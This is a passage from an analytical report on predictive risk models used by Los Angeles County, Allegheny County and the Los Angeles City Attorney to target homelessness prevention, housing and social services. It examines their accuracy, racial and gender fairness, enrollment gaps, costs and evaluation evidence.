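The lab sends a new list whenever the unit asks for one, which happened six times in 2023. County analysts screen the names, then choose half by lottery. The unit tries to reach that half. The others get no call and never learn that they were on the list, but researchers follow their records as the control group in a randomized trial.

People who enroll get a case manager for four months, with a possible two-month extension, and an average of $6,469 in aid. Each case manager has about 15 clients. A second lottery assigns each household one of two limits on aid, so that the county can learn whether an extra $2,000 makes a difference. The limit is $4,000 or $6,000 for single adults and starts at $6,000 or $8,000 for families.

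Case managers negotiate purchases with clients, then pay landlords and shops directly. Chris Schuchert, who worked with Escanuela, told the Los Angeles Times that he might talk a client down from $250 shoes to a $50 pair but approve an $800 bed for someone who sleeps badly. The program bought jeans for one client who had lost so much weight that her clothes didn't fit and she dreaded going out. Schuchert found Escanuela a therapist and advised her to leave the apartment before an eviction went on her record. She now rents a place in Pomona with her mother.

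Stories like these can't show who would have become homeless without the program. When the unit called Mashawn Cross in 2022, she had a housing voucher and faced no eviction or rent increase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A computer model predicts who will become homeless in L.A.* (2022). She had been homeless before and was struggling to pay her utility bills with about $200 a month in aid and what she made from recycling cans. She clearly needed the help, but she may have been among the roughly three in four people on the list who stay housed.

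### Consent and privacy

Cross had been working with her caseworker for months before she thought to ask, "How did you get my name to start with?" The county had combined her medical, benefits and other records and used them to score her before anyone phoned. People can refuse the help when they get the call, but the county has already scored them by then.

California Policy Lab can't see names in its copy of the data, which limits what its researchers can learn about anyone they might know. The lab calls the data "fully anonymized," but "de-identified" is a better description, because county staff can match the records back to people and must do so for the program to work.

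Callers from the Homelessness Prevention Unit introduce themselves as the Housing Stabilization Team because the word "homeless" can scare people, according to LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness*. This is probably kinder and may keep more people on the line, but they also learn less about why the county is calling. If calls, emails and letters all fail, the unit tries to reach the person through their medical provider.

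A score that depends on 580 variables is also hard to explain usefully to a client. In New York, by contrast, a Homebase worker can show applicants which of their answers added to their score. An explanation matters less for an offer of money than it would for a penalty, but without one, clients can't correct wrong records that affect their scores.

### The equity test

California Policy Lab tested the list for fairness on 2019 data covering 47,582 people. The false negative rate was 56% for Black people, 63% for white people and 65% for Hispanic or Latino people. It was 61% for men and 62% for women. Only the rate for Black people differed from the others by more than chance could easily explain.

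There were too few Asian American, Indigenous, Pacific Islander and multiracial people to analyze each group separately, so the lab combined them into one category, with a rate of 65%. This test wouldn't show whether the list misses Asian American people much more often than multiracial people, for example.

The lab concluded that the model is equitable and slightly better at predicting homelessness among Black people. But it may not rank their risk any more accurately. Black people are more likely to become homeless, so more of them will tend to score above a single cutoff, and that alone can put a larger share of those who become homeless on the list.

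The lab did not try to narrow the gap because Black people's higher risk results from discrimination and systemic racism. That choice seems right for a program that offers money. Adding more white and Hispanic people to the list would narrow the gap, but the unit already has more names than it can call, so each addition would lower everyone else's chance of getting a call.

A bigger problem is that the model scores only people who have recently used a county health service. "You have to be in the database," Janey Rountree, the lab's executive director, told the Los Angeles Times (2025). The equity test doesn't count anyone else who becomes homeless as a miss. Suppose only 40% of the people in some group who become homeless had recently used those services. A false negative rate of 65% among them would mean that the list missed 86% of everyone in the group who became homeless.

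Benefits records narrow the list further. More than 99% of the 1,620 people in the pilot had received CalFresh, California's food benefits, in the past five years. Patients who have never had food benefits may be at lower risk. But since most of the recorded homelessness comes from benefits data, the model may also be predicting whose homelessness the county is likely to record. This could disadvantage immigrants who can't get food benefits or are afraid to apply.

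Most of the people on the list also seem to have been homeless before. About 73% of those in the pilot had a homelessness flag in their benefits records from the past five years, although the county considered them stably housed when the model scored them. The Los Angeles model may therefore be weak at finding people who become homeless for the first time, as the Pittsburgh rental assistance model is. The published equity test doesn't check for this, because it compares results only by race, ethnicity and gender.

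### Who is lost between the list and the program

The unit tried to reach 1,620 people between May 2022 and February 2023, and 335 of them (21%) enrolled. Only 163 are known to have declined. Most of the rest either couldn't be reached or turned out not to qualify once the unit made contact. Vanderford told LAist that many people on the list are in and out of hospitals or can't afford reliable phone service, and that about half never called back.

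Black people made up 42.7% of those who enrolled and 28.8% of those who didn't. Hispanic or Latino people made up 34.6% of those who enrolled and 46.8% of those who didn't.

| | Black | White | Hispanic or Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who became homeless that the list caught (2019 test) | 44% | 37% | 35% |
| Share of people referred to the unit who enrolled (pilot) | 28% | 18% | 16% |
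| Estimated enrollment per 100 people who would become homeless, if the unit tried everyone on the list | 12 | 7 | 6 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because it combines data from different years and is based on the assumption that people who are going to become homeless enroll as often as others of the same race. But it suggests that enrollment adds more to the racial gap than the model does. The share of cases that the list alone catches is about 1.3 times as large for Black people as for Hispanic people, and after enrollment the ratio is about 2.2.

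Language explains little of the lower enrollment rate among Hispanic people. Only about 95 of the 1,620 people were listed as Spanish speakers, and about 10 of them enrolled. Even if all the Spanish speakers were Hispanic, excluding them would raise the Hispanic enrollment rate only from 16% to 17%. Family type may matter more, since 26% of families enrolled, compared with 18% of single adults. About 27% of women and 14% of men enrolled. People with a recent jail booking or mental health crisis were less likely to enroll.

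The unit has since become much better at reaching people. At first, case managers phoned possible clients every three days on top of their regular work. In September 2023 the unit started building a separate outreach team, which had four specialists and a manager by June 2024. The team now calls about once a week for up to three weeks, sends follow-up emails and contacts county workers who know the person. Staff think calling less often makes the offer seem less like a scam. The unit doesn't text people, because it is worried about breaking federal telemarketing rules.

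From February 2023 to September 2024, 35% of the people referred to the unit enrolled (30% of single adults and 43% of families). Blackwell and colleagues don't report these later rates by race. The unit says it monitors each stage of selection to make sure access is fair, so it should be able to check whether the gap between Black and Hispanic people has narrowed.

### The 71% result

Los Angeles County's *New Report* (July 2025) announced that people in the program were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach within 18 months than similar people who didn't enroll. The figure comes from the pilot that preceded the randomized trial. Blackwell and colleagues compared the 335 people who enrolled with the 1,285 who didn't, using a regression to adjust for differences in age, race, gender, location, past homelessness and use of county services.

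| Within 18 months of referral | Enrolled | Not enrolled, adjusted | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Any recorded homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | No |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Jail booking by the sheriff | 8.1% | 13.9% | Yes |
| Emergency or inpatient care at a county facility | 15.2% | 16.6% | No |

The headline result, a 71% reduction in shelter or outreach use, is a difference of only about 15 people. Of the 335 people who enrolled, about 6 used a shelter or met an outreach team, compared with about 21 expected from the comparison group's rate. About 89 had any recorded homelessness, which the model predicts and the trial will use as its main outcome, compared with about 104 expected. That difference is also about 15 people, but it is a 14% reduction because recorded homelessness is about five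 times as common as shelter or outreach use.

The program can also keep people out of shelters even when it doesn't prevent them from becoming homeless. Moran describes a client who had nowhere to go after a falling-out with his partner. His case manager paid for a night in a motel and found him shared housing the next day. The client was briefly homeless but would not have appeared in shelter records.

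The people who enrolled may have been at lower risk of homelessness to begin with. Suppose the unit refers 1,000 people to outreach, of whom 200 are in the middle of an eviction and have had their phones cut off. Without help, 14% of these 200 will enter a shelter, compared with 2% of the other 800. The unit reaches none of the 200 and enrolls 200 of the others. Even if the program has no effect, only 4 of those who enrolled (2%) will enter a shelter, compared with 40 of the 800 people who didn't enroll (5%), so the program would seem to have cut shelter use by 60%.

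Blackwell and colleagues caution that their result may not show an effect of the program, because they can't adjust for events missing from their data, such as an eviction. They also suspect the gaps in arrests and mental health crises partly reflect earlier differences, since people who enrolled had fewer of both before enrolling.

Timing may add to the bias. The researchers count from the day the unit received a person's name, so that both groups have the same starting point. But the unit has to enroll people while they are still housed. Someone who lost their home a week after referral would usually have missed the chance to enroll, so their homelessness would be counted in the comparison group.

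To get around some of these problems, the researchers compared people assigned to different case managers. The unit had made these assignments at random, apart from matching families and Spanish speakers with specialists. Some case managers were much better than others at getting people to enroll. Being assigned to one whose enrollment rate was 13.3 percentage points higher raised a person's chance of enrolling by 12.7 points and lowered their chance of using shelter or outreach services by 1.8 points. The effect on any recorded homelessness was 2.2 points and not statistically significant.

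This is better evidence that something the case managers did helped, because people with cut-off phones were about equally likely to get any of them. But it doesn't isolate the effect of enrolling, since a case manager who is good at winning people's trust may also be better at the rest of the job. The effect also looks a little too large. If enrolling reduces shelter and outreach use by 4.4 points, as the main comparison suggests, enrolling 12.7 more people out of every 100 should reduce overall use by about 0.6 points. The estimate is three times that, although its margin of error includes 0.6.

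The unit's own success rates are less informative. It reports that 86% of participants had permanent housing, which could mean living with relatives, when they left the program only four to six months after joining. About 69% of the people who didn't enroll had no recorded homelessness over 18 months.

### Costs and the 2026 budget

In the 2023–24 budget year, the unit spent $8.6 million on 700 households, or $12,286 each, including staff. Vanderford told Moran that preventing homelessness costs around $6,000 a person, compared with tens of thousands of dollars to house someone who is already homeless. The $6,000 covers only the aid. The comparison also assumes that every client would otherwise have lost their housing, but most would have kept it.

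If the program lowers recorded homelessness by 4.3 percentage points, it spends about $286,000 for each case it prevents. That estimate is very uncertain because the 4.3-point difference could be due to chance. It also leaves out the value of paid debts, treatment for depression and any other benefits to clients. If the reduction were 10 points, the cost would be about $123,000 per case.

The unit began with $3 million, half from a county sales tax and half from the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, and later received about $26 million in federal pandemic aid. It now depends on Measure A, a newer county sales tax. In a presentation on the draft budget for 2026–27, Los Angeles County (2025) kept the unit's 300 places but did not list 375 places from the previous year's plan, which were in prevention programs run by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority. In January, Los Angeles County (2026)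 proposed another $191,000 to maintain the unit's funding. The following month, the Board of Supervisors approved an $843 million homelessness plan with nearly $200 million in cuts, including large cuts to prevention programs, LAist reports.

Protecting the unit while cutting other prevention programs changes who can get help. The county's other prevention programs served only 42 people on California Policy Lab's 2019 list, which the lab presents as a sign that the model finds people those programs miss. But the programs also served 2,480 people who weren't on the list. Many may have been at lower risk, but some will have had no recent county health record, so the unit couldn't have called them. If the programs that people can apply to shrink, the unit can't make up the loss for people the model doesn't score.

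In June 2026 the supervisors voted to create a county web page listing prevention services and told staff to design a referral system with a "triage tool" to direct people to the right service, according to *LACo Supervisors Unanimously Approve Homelessness Prevention Services Plan* (2026). It isn't clear whether the tool will use the lab's model. A referral system that people can contact directly could help those who aren't in the database, if the services it refers them to still have funding.

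### The trial due in 2027

The randomized trial began in February 2023 and should avoid the selection problem, because a lottery decides whom the unit tries to reach. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* still gives 2027 as the expected date for results. The researchers will compare everyone the lottery selected with everyone it didn't, whether or not they enrolled. They need about 1,000 people to enroll and 18 months of records for each.

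Low enrollment makes an effect harder to detect. At an enrollment rate of 35%, the unit has to try to enroll about 2,900 people to get 1,000. If enrolling lowers recorded homelessness by 4.3 points, as in the pilot, recorded homelessness across all 2,900 will fall by only 1.5 points, because 65% of them received no help from the program. With a control group of the same size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Adjusting for people's earlier records would help somewhat, but the effect among those who enroll may still need to be around 7 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The trial could find no significant reduction in homelessness even if the program works as well as the pilot suggested.

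## Ranking homeless people for housing in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County uses a predictive model to help decide which homeless people get a place in long-term housing. In 2019, about 800 places became available and the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The shortage may be worse now. The county's longer-term programs had about 2,960 beds in January 2020, according to the developers' account of the model, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). By January 2025, the number of beds had fallen to about 1,850.

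### From a phone call to a waiting list

To get federal money, local homelessness systems must run coordinated entry, a process that assesses homeless people and ranks them for housing. In Allegheny County, an office called the Allegheny Link runs it. Staff confirm that a caller is homeless, produce a risk score, and ask about circumstances that qualify the caller for certain programs, such as military service, domestic violence or a disability.

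Whether someone is chronically homeless matters most for permanent supportive housing, which has no time limit. Under federal rules, people are chronically homeless if they have a disability and have been homeless either for 12 months in a row or at least four separate times within three years, for a total of 12 months. Rapid rehousing, which offers temporary help with rent, doesn't require a disability.

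When a provider has an opening, the county refers someone from the waiting list, but a high score doesn't guarantee a home. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) explains that staff take anyone off the list after 45 days without contact, unless that person is in a shelter or an outreach program. Others turn down the offer, or are in a hospital or jail when it comes.

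### An interview that scored Black people lower

Until August 2020 the county scored homeless people with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), the most common housing assessment in the country. The interview could take 45 minutes and included questions about self-harm, selling sex and running drugs. The publisher set the points for each answer and explained little about how it chose them.

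In early 2020, the county asked 29 shelter residents about the interview. They found it long, repetitive and upsetting, according to *Report on Client Focus Groups* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020). But they liked that everyone had to answer the same questions.

The VI-SPDAT also did little better than guessing at predicting jail bookings, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency room visits, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.59. Many people with a jail record told the interviewer that they had never been in jail, perhaps because they feared that admitting it would hurt their chances of getting housing. The Centre for Social Data Analytics found early signs that some groups were less willing than others to disclose their past.

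On the VI-SPDAT, Black single adults scored 7.5 on average and white single adults 8.4, on a scale of 1 to 16. Cheng and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found racial bias in the VI-SPDAT. A lower average doesn't prove bias, since one group could be at lower risk. But the county's new model gave the same Black clients an average of 6.5 out of 10 and the white clients 6.3. The new model's scores may also be skewed, because it predicts jail bookings and police may arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. Still, the VI-SPDAT was also poor at predicting hospital visits, so there is little reason to trust its ranking over the model's.

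Black and white clients with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to get a place in a program. This suggests that the racial gap in placements came largely from the scores rather than from how staff used them. The VI-SPDAT's publishers announced in December 2020 that they would phase it out.

### Three predictions and one score

The county launched the Allegheny Housing Assessment on August 28, 2020. It originally combined three models, which predict whether, in the next 12 months, a person will be booked into jail, have a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, or visit an emergency room four or more times. The county treats these events as signs of harm from homelessness.

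The models use data from the county's data warehouse, which also supplies data for the county's rental-assistance model and child-welfare scores. The warehouse lacks records of privately insured treatment, but more than 90% of clients had Medicaid or no insurance. The developers trained the first version on 5,531 assessments from 2016 and early 2017. They used a form of logistic regression that drops variables with little predictive value. The jail model, for example, kept 34 of 1,106 variables.

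Each model gives a person a score from 1 to 20, which the county converts into points.

| Score from one model | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 |
| 18 or 19 | 4 |
| 15 to 17 | 3 |
| 10 to 14 | 2 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 |

Suppose a man scores 20 for jail, 12 for emergency room visits and 6 for a psychiatric stay. He gets 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 points out of a possible 15. The developers divided the totals into ten groups of about equal size, which became the final scores from 1 to 10. They used points instead of a single model predicting any of the three events because the most common event, frequent emergency room visits, would have dominated such a model.

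In tests on old data, the combined score had an AUC of 0.83 for psychiatric stays, 0.79 for emergency room visits and 0.71 for jail. The developers also checked it against deaths, which the models don't predict. According to the county's current figure, people with scores in the top tenth were about twice as likely as everyone else to die within a year.

The developers also tried to predict future homelessness, the obvious choice for a housing program, but rejected the results. The county records homelessness only when someone uses a shelter or meets an outreach worker. Three experimental models had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.72, and the people they ranked highest were, if anything, less likely to die than the others, partly because a person has to stay alive to keep using shelters. The developers concluded that people with long records of homelessness probably aren't the worst off.

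### A survey for people with thin records

The models would rate a person who has just arrived from another state as low risk, because that person has no local jail or hospital records. The developers therefore built a survey version, which also gives a score from 1 to 10. They dropped 39 VI-SPDAT questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, then used the remaining questions that best predicted the same three events.

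Staff must use the survey if the county has had an ID number for the person for less than 90 days, or if the person moved to the county in the past 90 days, hasn't lived there consistently or is fleeing domestic violence. They sometimes use it for other reasons too. The county then takes the higher of the two scores.

Taking the higher score protects people with few records, but it also lets the survey raise someone's ranking and never lower it. Among people who had both scores, the two were essentially unrelated. If two unrelated scores each ran evenly from 1 to 10, either one would average 5.5, but the higher of the two would average about 7.2, so being given the survey can affect a person's chance of getting housing.

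The developers expected staff to need the survey in fewer than 10% of cases. In the only published evaluation of the tool's effect on racial disparities, staff used the survey in 18% of single adults' assessments. The county now estimates that about 5% of people have too little data for a score.

### Whether the racial gap shrank

That evaluation, by Cheng and colleagues, covers 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the switch. The researchers counted a person as served if a housing program enrolled them, which doesn't always mean they had moved in.

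| | Black | White | Gap in percentage points | White rate ÷ Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served under the VI-SPDAT | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 | 1.21 |
| Served under the new tool | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 | 1.19 |

After the switch, enrollment rates rose by about a third for both Black and white clients, so the gap between them grew slightly in percentage points and barely changed as a ratio. If Black clients had been served at the same rate as white clients after the switch, about 43 more of them would have enrolled.

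The researchers found no significant reduction in the disparity, but this does not show that it stayed the same. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the 0.7-point increase has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true gap could have almost disappeared or more than doubled.

The tool changed who got housing. Before the switch, people with high scores on the new model were no more likely to be served than people with low scores, once the researchers adjusted for eligibility. Afterward, each extra point raised the odds of being served by about a third. White clients with a score of 9 or 10 had been served more often than Black clients with the same score. That difference seemed to disappear after the switch, but when the researchers tested this with regressions, they couldn't rule out chance.

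The developers had expected a much larger shift. They simulated how the county would fill 415 places for single people and youth if it followed its priority rules strictly. Black people would have received 127 of the places (31%) under the VI-SPDAT and 203 (49%) under the new tool. In the evaluation, their share of enrollments rose only from roughly 46% to 47%. Most of the predicted gain arose because the simulated version of the old system gave Black people a smaller share of places than the real one did.

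Three of the four researchers had a connection to the tool or the county. Rhema Vaithianathan led the tool's development. Alexandra Chouldechova, who derived the fairness equation that links base rates to error rates, had advised on its methods, and another researcher had been a part-time intern at the county. The county could comment on a draft but couldn't block publication. The researchers disclose all this, and their main result does little to promote the tool.

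The pandemic is a bigger problem for the study. Pennsylvania issued a stay-at-home order for the county in March 2020, five months before the tool's launch, and the county changed its programs to reduce the number of homeless people. Enrollment rates were already rising for both groups, so the tool can't account for the whole increase. Other changes in housing policy or in who was homeless could also have hidden an effect of the tool on the racial gap.

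### Where the remaining gap comes from

After the switch, staff gave the survey to 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. White clients more often had limited county records, little use of services or an inconsistent history of living in the county. They also scored higher on the survey, averaging 6.1 compared with 5.1 for Black clients. As a result, the final score came from the survey for 20.7% of white clients and 8.0% of Black clients.

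Of the people ranked by the survey, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients were served. That leaves rates of about 22% for white clients and 20% for Black clients among people ranked by the records, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the overall racial gap therefore comes from a fairly small group whom the main model didn't rank.

This doesn't prove the survey is biased. Black clients ranked lower on it, had different records and met different eligibility rules. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted for these differences, they still estimated a sizable disadvantage for Black clients who took the survey, but with fewer than 400 people the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

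Eligibility rules also affect Black and white clients differently, even though staff apply the same rules to everyone. After the switch, 38.6% of white clients and 35.4% of Black clients were chronically homeless. White clients were slightly more likely to report a disability, while Black clients were slightly more likely to be veterans. These differences are small, but the rules strongly affect who gets served. A regression using only the score, race and the date of the switch explains very little of who gets served, with a standard measure of fit of 0.03. Adding eligibility, age and gender raises that measure to 0.28. A score that treats Black and white people alike therefore has a limited effect, because other rules decide most of the outcome.

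### Retraining on data the tool has shaped

The housing model has the same feedback problem as the rental-assistance model, because the housing it helps allocate changes the outcomes used to retrain it. Suppose 100 applicants have long jail records. The tool ranks them near the top, and 80 of them get housing. Only 8 of those 80 go back to jail, compared with 10 of the 20 who don't get housing. Since 18 of the 100 went back to jail, a model retrained on their records would estimate the risk for such people at 18%, even though their risk without housing is 50%.

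The county faced this problem when it updated the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes two steps to deal with it. Analysts first trained the models only on people who did not get housing, so that the models estimate a person's risk without housing. In the example, this gives the correct figure of 50%.

But removing the people who got housing creates another imbalance. If 80 of 100 high-risk applicants and 5 of 100 low-risk applicants get housing, the training data will include just 20 high-risk people and 95 low-risk ones, and the model will mostly learn about the wrong group. The analysts therefore estimated each applicant's chance of getting housing and gave more weight to unhoused people who had been likely to get it. In the example, each of the 20 would count five times and each of the 95 about 1.05 times, restoring the original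 balance of 100 to 100.

The correction works only if the unhoused people resemble the housed people they stand in for, and they may not. Someone with a high score may have missed out on housing because they were in jail when a place came up, which would make similar people look riskier than they are. Others may have dropped off the list after finding an apartment, making people like them look less risky than they are. The analysts predicted quite accurately who would get housing (AUC 0.88), but that doesn't show whether the two groups are otherwise alike.

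In 2020, the developers had less reason to worry that housing had distorted their data. They trained a version of the models without the people who had received housing and got similar scores. The distortion was small because the county, using the VI-SPDAT, had assigned housing with little relation to the risks the models predict.

### What changed in the 2026 update

The county published the details of the update in January 2026. The new models use 18,008 assessments from 2016 to mid-2024. The main change is a fourth model, which predicts whether a person will use a shelter or have contact with street outreach in the next 12 months. It makes up half of the final score, and the three original outcomes make up a sixth each.

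| Outcome within 12 months | Base rate | AUC, old version | AUC, updated version | Precision for scores of 8 to 10, old version | Precision for scores of 8 to 10, updated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded homelessness | 32% | 0.54 | 0.68 | 41% | 56% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 34% | 34% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 28% | 28% |
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 15% | 17% |

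An AUC of 0.54 is close to guessing. For about five years the county used the tool to rank homeless people for housing, though it could barely predict which of them would go on using shelters or outreach. The update corrects much of this weakness and predicts the other outcomes almost as well as before. It also did better than the old version on new cases. Of the people it scored 10 between March and May 2025, 19.0% used a shelter or had contact with outreach within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of those the old version scored 10 and 8.3% of everyone assessed.

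The new homelessness model isn't clearly more accurate than the ones the developers rejected. Its AUC is 0.71, and the best of the 2020 experiments reached 0.72. The county has changed its reasoning, and now argues that the people most likely to remain homeless have the most to gain because these housing programs practically eliminate future homelessness. People with scores of 8 to 10 also die at about the same rate under both versions (4.4% and 4.5%), which eases one of the developers' concerns.

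The county doesn't seem to have updated the survey version to match the main tool. It still describes the survey version as a combination of the three original models, and that version's AUC for homelessness is 0.55. A 10 on the survey may therefore no longer mean the same as a 10 on the main tool, yet the county still ranks people scored by either one in a single list.

It is also unclear whether the updated models use race, because two documents from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, dated the same month, seem to conflict. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the department says that the models don't use race. But its technical report lists race and ethnicity among the 30 demographic variables that the analysts considered, and the homelessness model kept 29 of them.

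### Fewer women at the top

With the update, women's share of the single adults who scored 10, the group most likely to get housing, fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with scores of 7 or more, it fell from 83% to 71%. The racial makeup of both groups hardly changed.

The county attributes the shift to a difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women had recorded homelessness within a year. Much of that difference is probably real, but the records may exaggerate it, because the shared homelessness database leaves out clients of domestic violence organizations. It also leaves out women who stay with an abusive partner to avoid the street. The county sets aside some housing for people fleeing abuse, which should help some of the women the new model misses.

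Before the launch, the county hired Eticas, a consultancy that audits algorithms, to review the tool. The review, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), found that the tool missed women more often than men. Among single adults who later had a psychiatric hospital stay, it failed to give a high score to 54% of the women and 41% of the men. Among those who later made frequent emergency room visits, it missed 57% of the women and 41% of the men.

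The reviewers rated the risk to women as medium and described the difference as less than 10 percentage points, although it was 13 and 16 points in their own figures. They treated a difference as problematic only if one group's rate was more than 50% higher than the other's, so a tool could miss many more women than men and still pass.

In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that "any gender disparity is of concern" and promised to review error rates at least monthly. Yet the county concluded in 2026 that the update doesn't substantially shift who gets housing. That conclusion fairly describes the results by race, but it is harder to defend for single women, whose share of the top scores fell by almost a quarter.

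The review found a low risk of racial discrimination. Among single adults, the tool missed a slightly larger share of white people than Black people for the two health outcomes, and a larger share of Black people for jail (62%, compared with 52% of white people). The results for families were less reassuring. Among people in families who went on to make frequent emergency room visits, the tool missed 64% of Black people and 55% of white people. In the developers' simulation, Black families also got 14 fewer of the 192 places than they would have under the VI-SPDAT. The 2024 evaluation left families out, so nobody seems to have published what happened to them.

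Castillo and colleagues recommended rebuilding the model at least once a year. The county agreed that regular rebuilds were necessary and said it had asked the developers for one after the first year. It updated the tool in November 2020, three months after launch, but didn't begin the next update until the fall of 2024. By then the old version seems to have become much less accurate. Its AUC for psychiatric stays was 0.66 in the county's latest test, compared with 0.83 in 2020, though the two tests cover different groups of people. The county also planned to invite bids for an evaluation in 2021, but it isn't clear whether it did.

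### What homeless people and caseworkers object to

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, five workers from nonprofits and four county outreach workers. The researchers don't name the county or the tool, but their description matches the Allegheny Housing Assessment. They used comic strips to explain each decision behind the tool, asked participants what they would have done, and then told them what the county did.

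Several participants thought the tool served the county's interests more than theirs. Jail, psychiatric wards and emergency rooms are expensive for the public, and one nonprofit worker suspected that the tool measured cost more than "actual harms to actual people." A formerly homeless participant thought the tool favored people who cause trouble for others over people who suffer quietly.

The link with deaths is evidence that the three outcomes reflect serious harm and not just cost. But the outcomes can still miss people who are suffering and rarely use services. The developers acknowledge, for example, that someone without transportation may visit the emergency room less often and be in worse health. A shelter resident in the county's focus groups raised the opposite problem, that people sometimes go to a hospital to find shelter. Giving half the weight to homelessness partly answers the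 objection about cost, though the county still measures homelessness by the services people use.

Some participants rejected ranking people at all because they consider housing a right. The developers acknowledge that no system of priorities can make up for a lack of housing, and that providing more housing takes more money.

Participants also felt they had lost their say. Under the VI-SPDAT, nonprofit staff could suggest new questions about once a year. After the county switched to the model, staff heard little more about it. The interviews suggest that homeless people could give useful feedback on the tool, although one county worker doubted it. People with no technical training identified the same weakness in the outcomes that the developers had written about. The study had only 21 participants, many recruited through county workers and nonprofits, so it can't show how common these views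 are.

The shelter residents in the county's focus groups had been more positive. Most preferred the new process to the interview, provided the data were accurate and they could check them. A person can be glad to avoid a painful interview and still object to its replacement. The focus groups also took place before launch, when the tool had not yet ranked anyone.

The county has responded to some of these concerns. Clients can look up their records through an online portal and report mistakes, and staff can ask for a case discussion if a score doesn't fit what a person has told them. But nobody can opt out of being scored if the county has enough data to score them. Homeless people in the focus groups also wanted to know where they stood on the waiting list, and six years later the county says it is still considering how to tell them.

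## Offering services to people with arrest records in Los Angeles and Chicago

Allegheny County treats a likely jail booking as a reason to offer a homeless person a place to live. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanors in the city, worked with researchers on a similar idea. Some people return to the office repeatedly on minor charges, but prosecutors may not notice the pattern because they have heavy caseloads and poorly linked records. Rodolfa and colleagues' *Case Study* (2020) describes a model that predicts who is likely to have another case. A new unit in the office could then prepare an offer of social services in advance, as an alternative to ordinary prosecution.

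This offer is harder to refuse than a phone call from Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit, because a person who says no still faces the charge. The model doesn't create the charge, though, and if someone on the list never comes back, the only loss is some wasted work by the office.

### Equal recall with separate cutoffs

People who return with a new case and have no plan prepared for them have the most to lose. The researchers therefore judged fairness by recall, here the share of people with a new case who were already on the list, and aimed for the same recall in each racial group.

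Equalizing recall also equalizes the false negative rate, but the two measures can give very different impressions of a gap, as Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. When an agency can help only a few people, even a good list misses nearly everyone in need. If it reaches 4% of those in need in one group and 2% in another, the false negative rates are 96% and 98%, which look almost the same even though a person in need in the first group is twice as likely to get help.

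Lowering a group's cutoff puts more of its members on the list, so its recall rises or stays the same. To equalize recall without changing the length of the list, analysts can lower the cutoff for the group with lower recall and raise it for the other group.

Suppose the office can prepare 100 plans, and the scores are calibrated, so 70% of people with a score of 70% will have a new case. With a single cutoff of 70%, the list includes 80 people from group A (60 with a score of 80% and 20 with a score of 70%) and 20 people from group B (10 with each score). Another 20 people in group B have a score of 60%. The office could instead set the cutoff at 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

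| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who will have a new case | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| On the list with one cutoff | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| … of whom will have a new case | 62 | 15 | 77 |
| Recall with one cutoff | 39% | 17% | 31% |
| On the list with separate cutoffs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| … of whom will have a new case | 48 | 27 | 75 |
| Recall with separate cutoffs | 30% | 30% | 30% |

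The office has replaced 20 people who scored 70%, of whom 14 will have a new case, with 20 who scored 60%, of whom 12 will. Precision falls from 77% to 75%. The actual drop in Los Angeles was about the same, from 72.7% to 70.7%, or two fewer people per 100 who would have a new case.

How much precision falls depends on the scores of the people just below the cutoff. If the 20 people added from group B had scores of 10%, only two of them would have a new case, and precision would fall by 12 points. Equalizing recall reduced precision so much in the invented example of tenants at risk of losing their homes because everyone left off the list had a score of 2%.

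The 20 people in group A who lose their places also have a fair complaint, because they are at higher risk than the people who replace them.

Equal recall doesn't narrow existing gaps between groups either. If the services prevented half of the new cases among the people on the list, new cases would fall by 15% in both groups, from 160 to 136 in group A and from 90 to about 77 in group B, so the ratio between the groups would stay the same. To reduce that ratio, the office would need higher recall for group A.

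Uneven policing makes a new court case a poor measure of who breaks the law. This matters less here because the program aims to keep people from cycling through the courts, and people arrested unfairly need that help too.

It isn't clear whether prosecutors ever used the list. According to *Case Study*, the office was "implementing the system internally." Rodolfa and colleagues later called the work a deployment, but no published results seem to show how many people received an offer or whether it kept them out of court.

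### Testing the cost in other places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tried separate cutoffs in four other settings to see whether the loss of accuracy would be as small as in Los Angeles. They used data from one period to set the cutoffs and data from the next to check them, as an agency would have to do.

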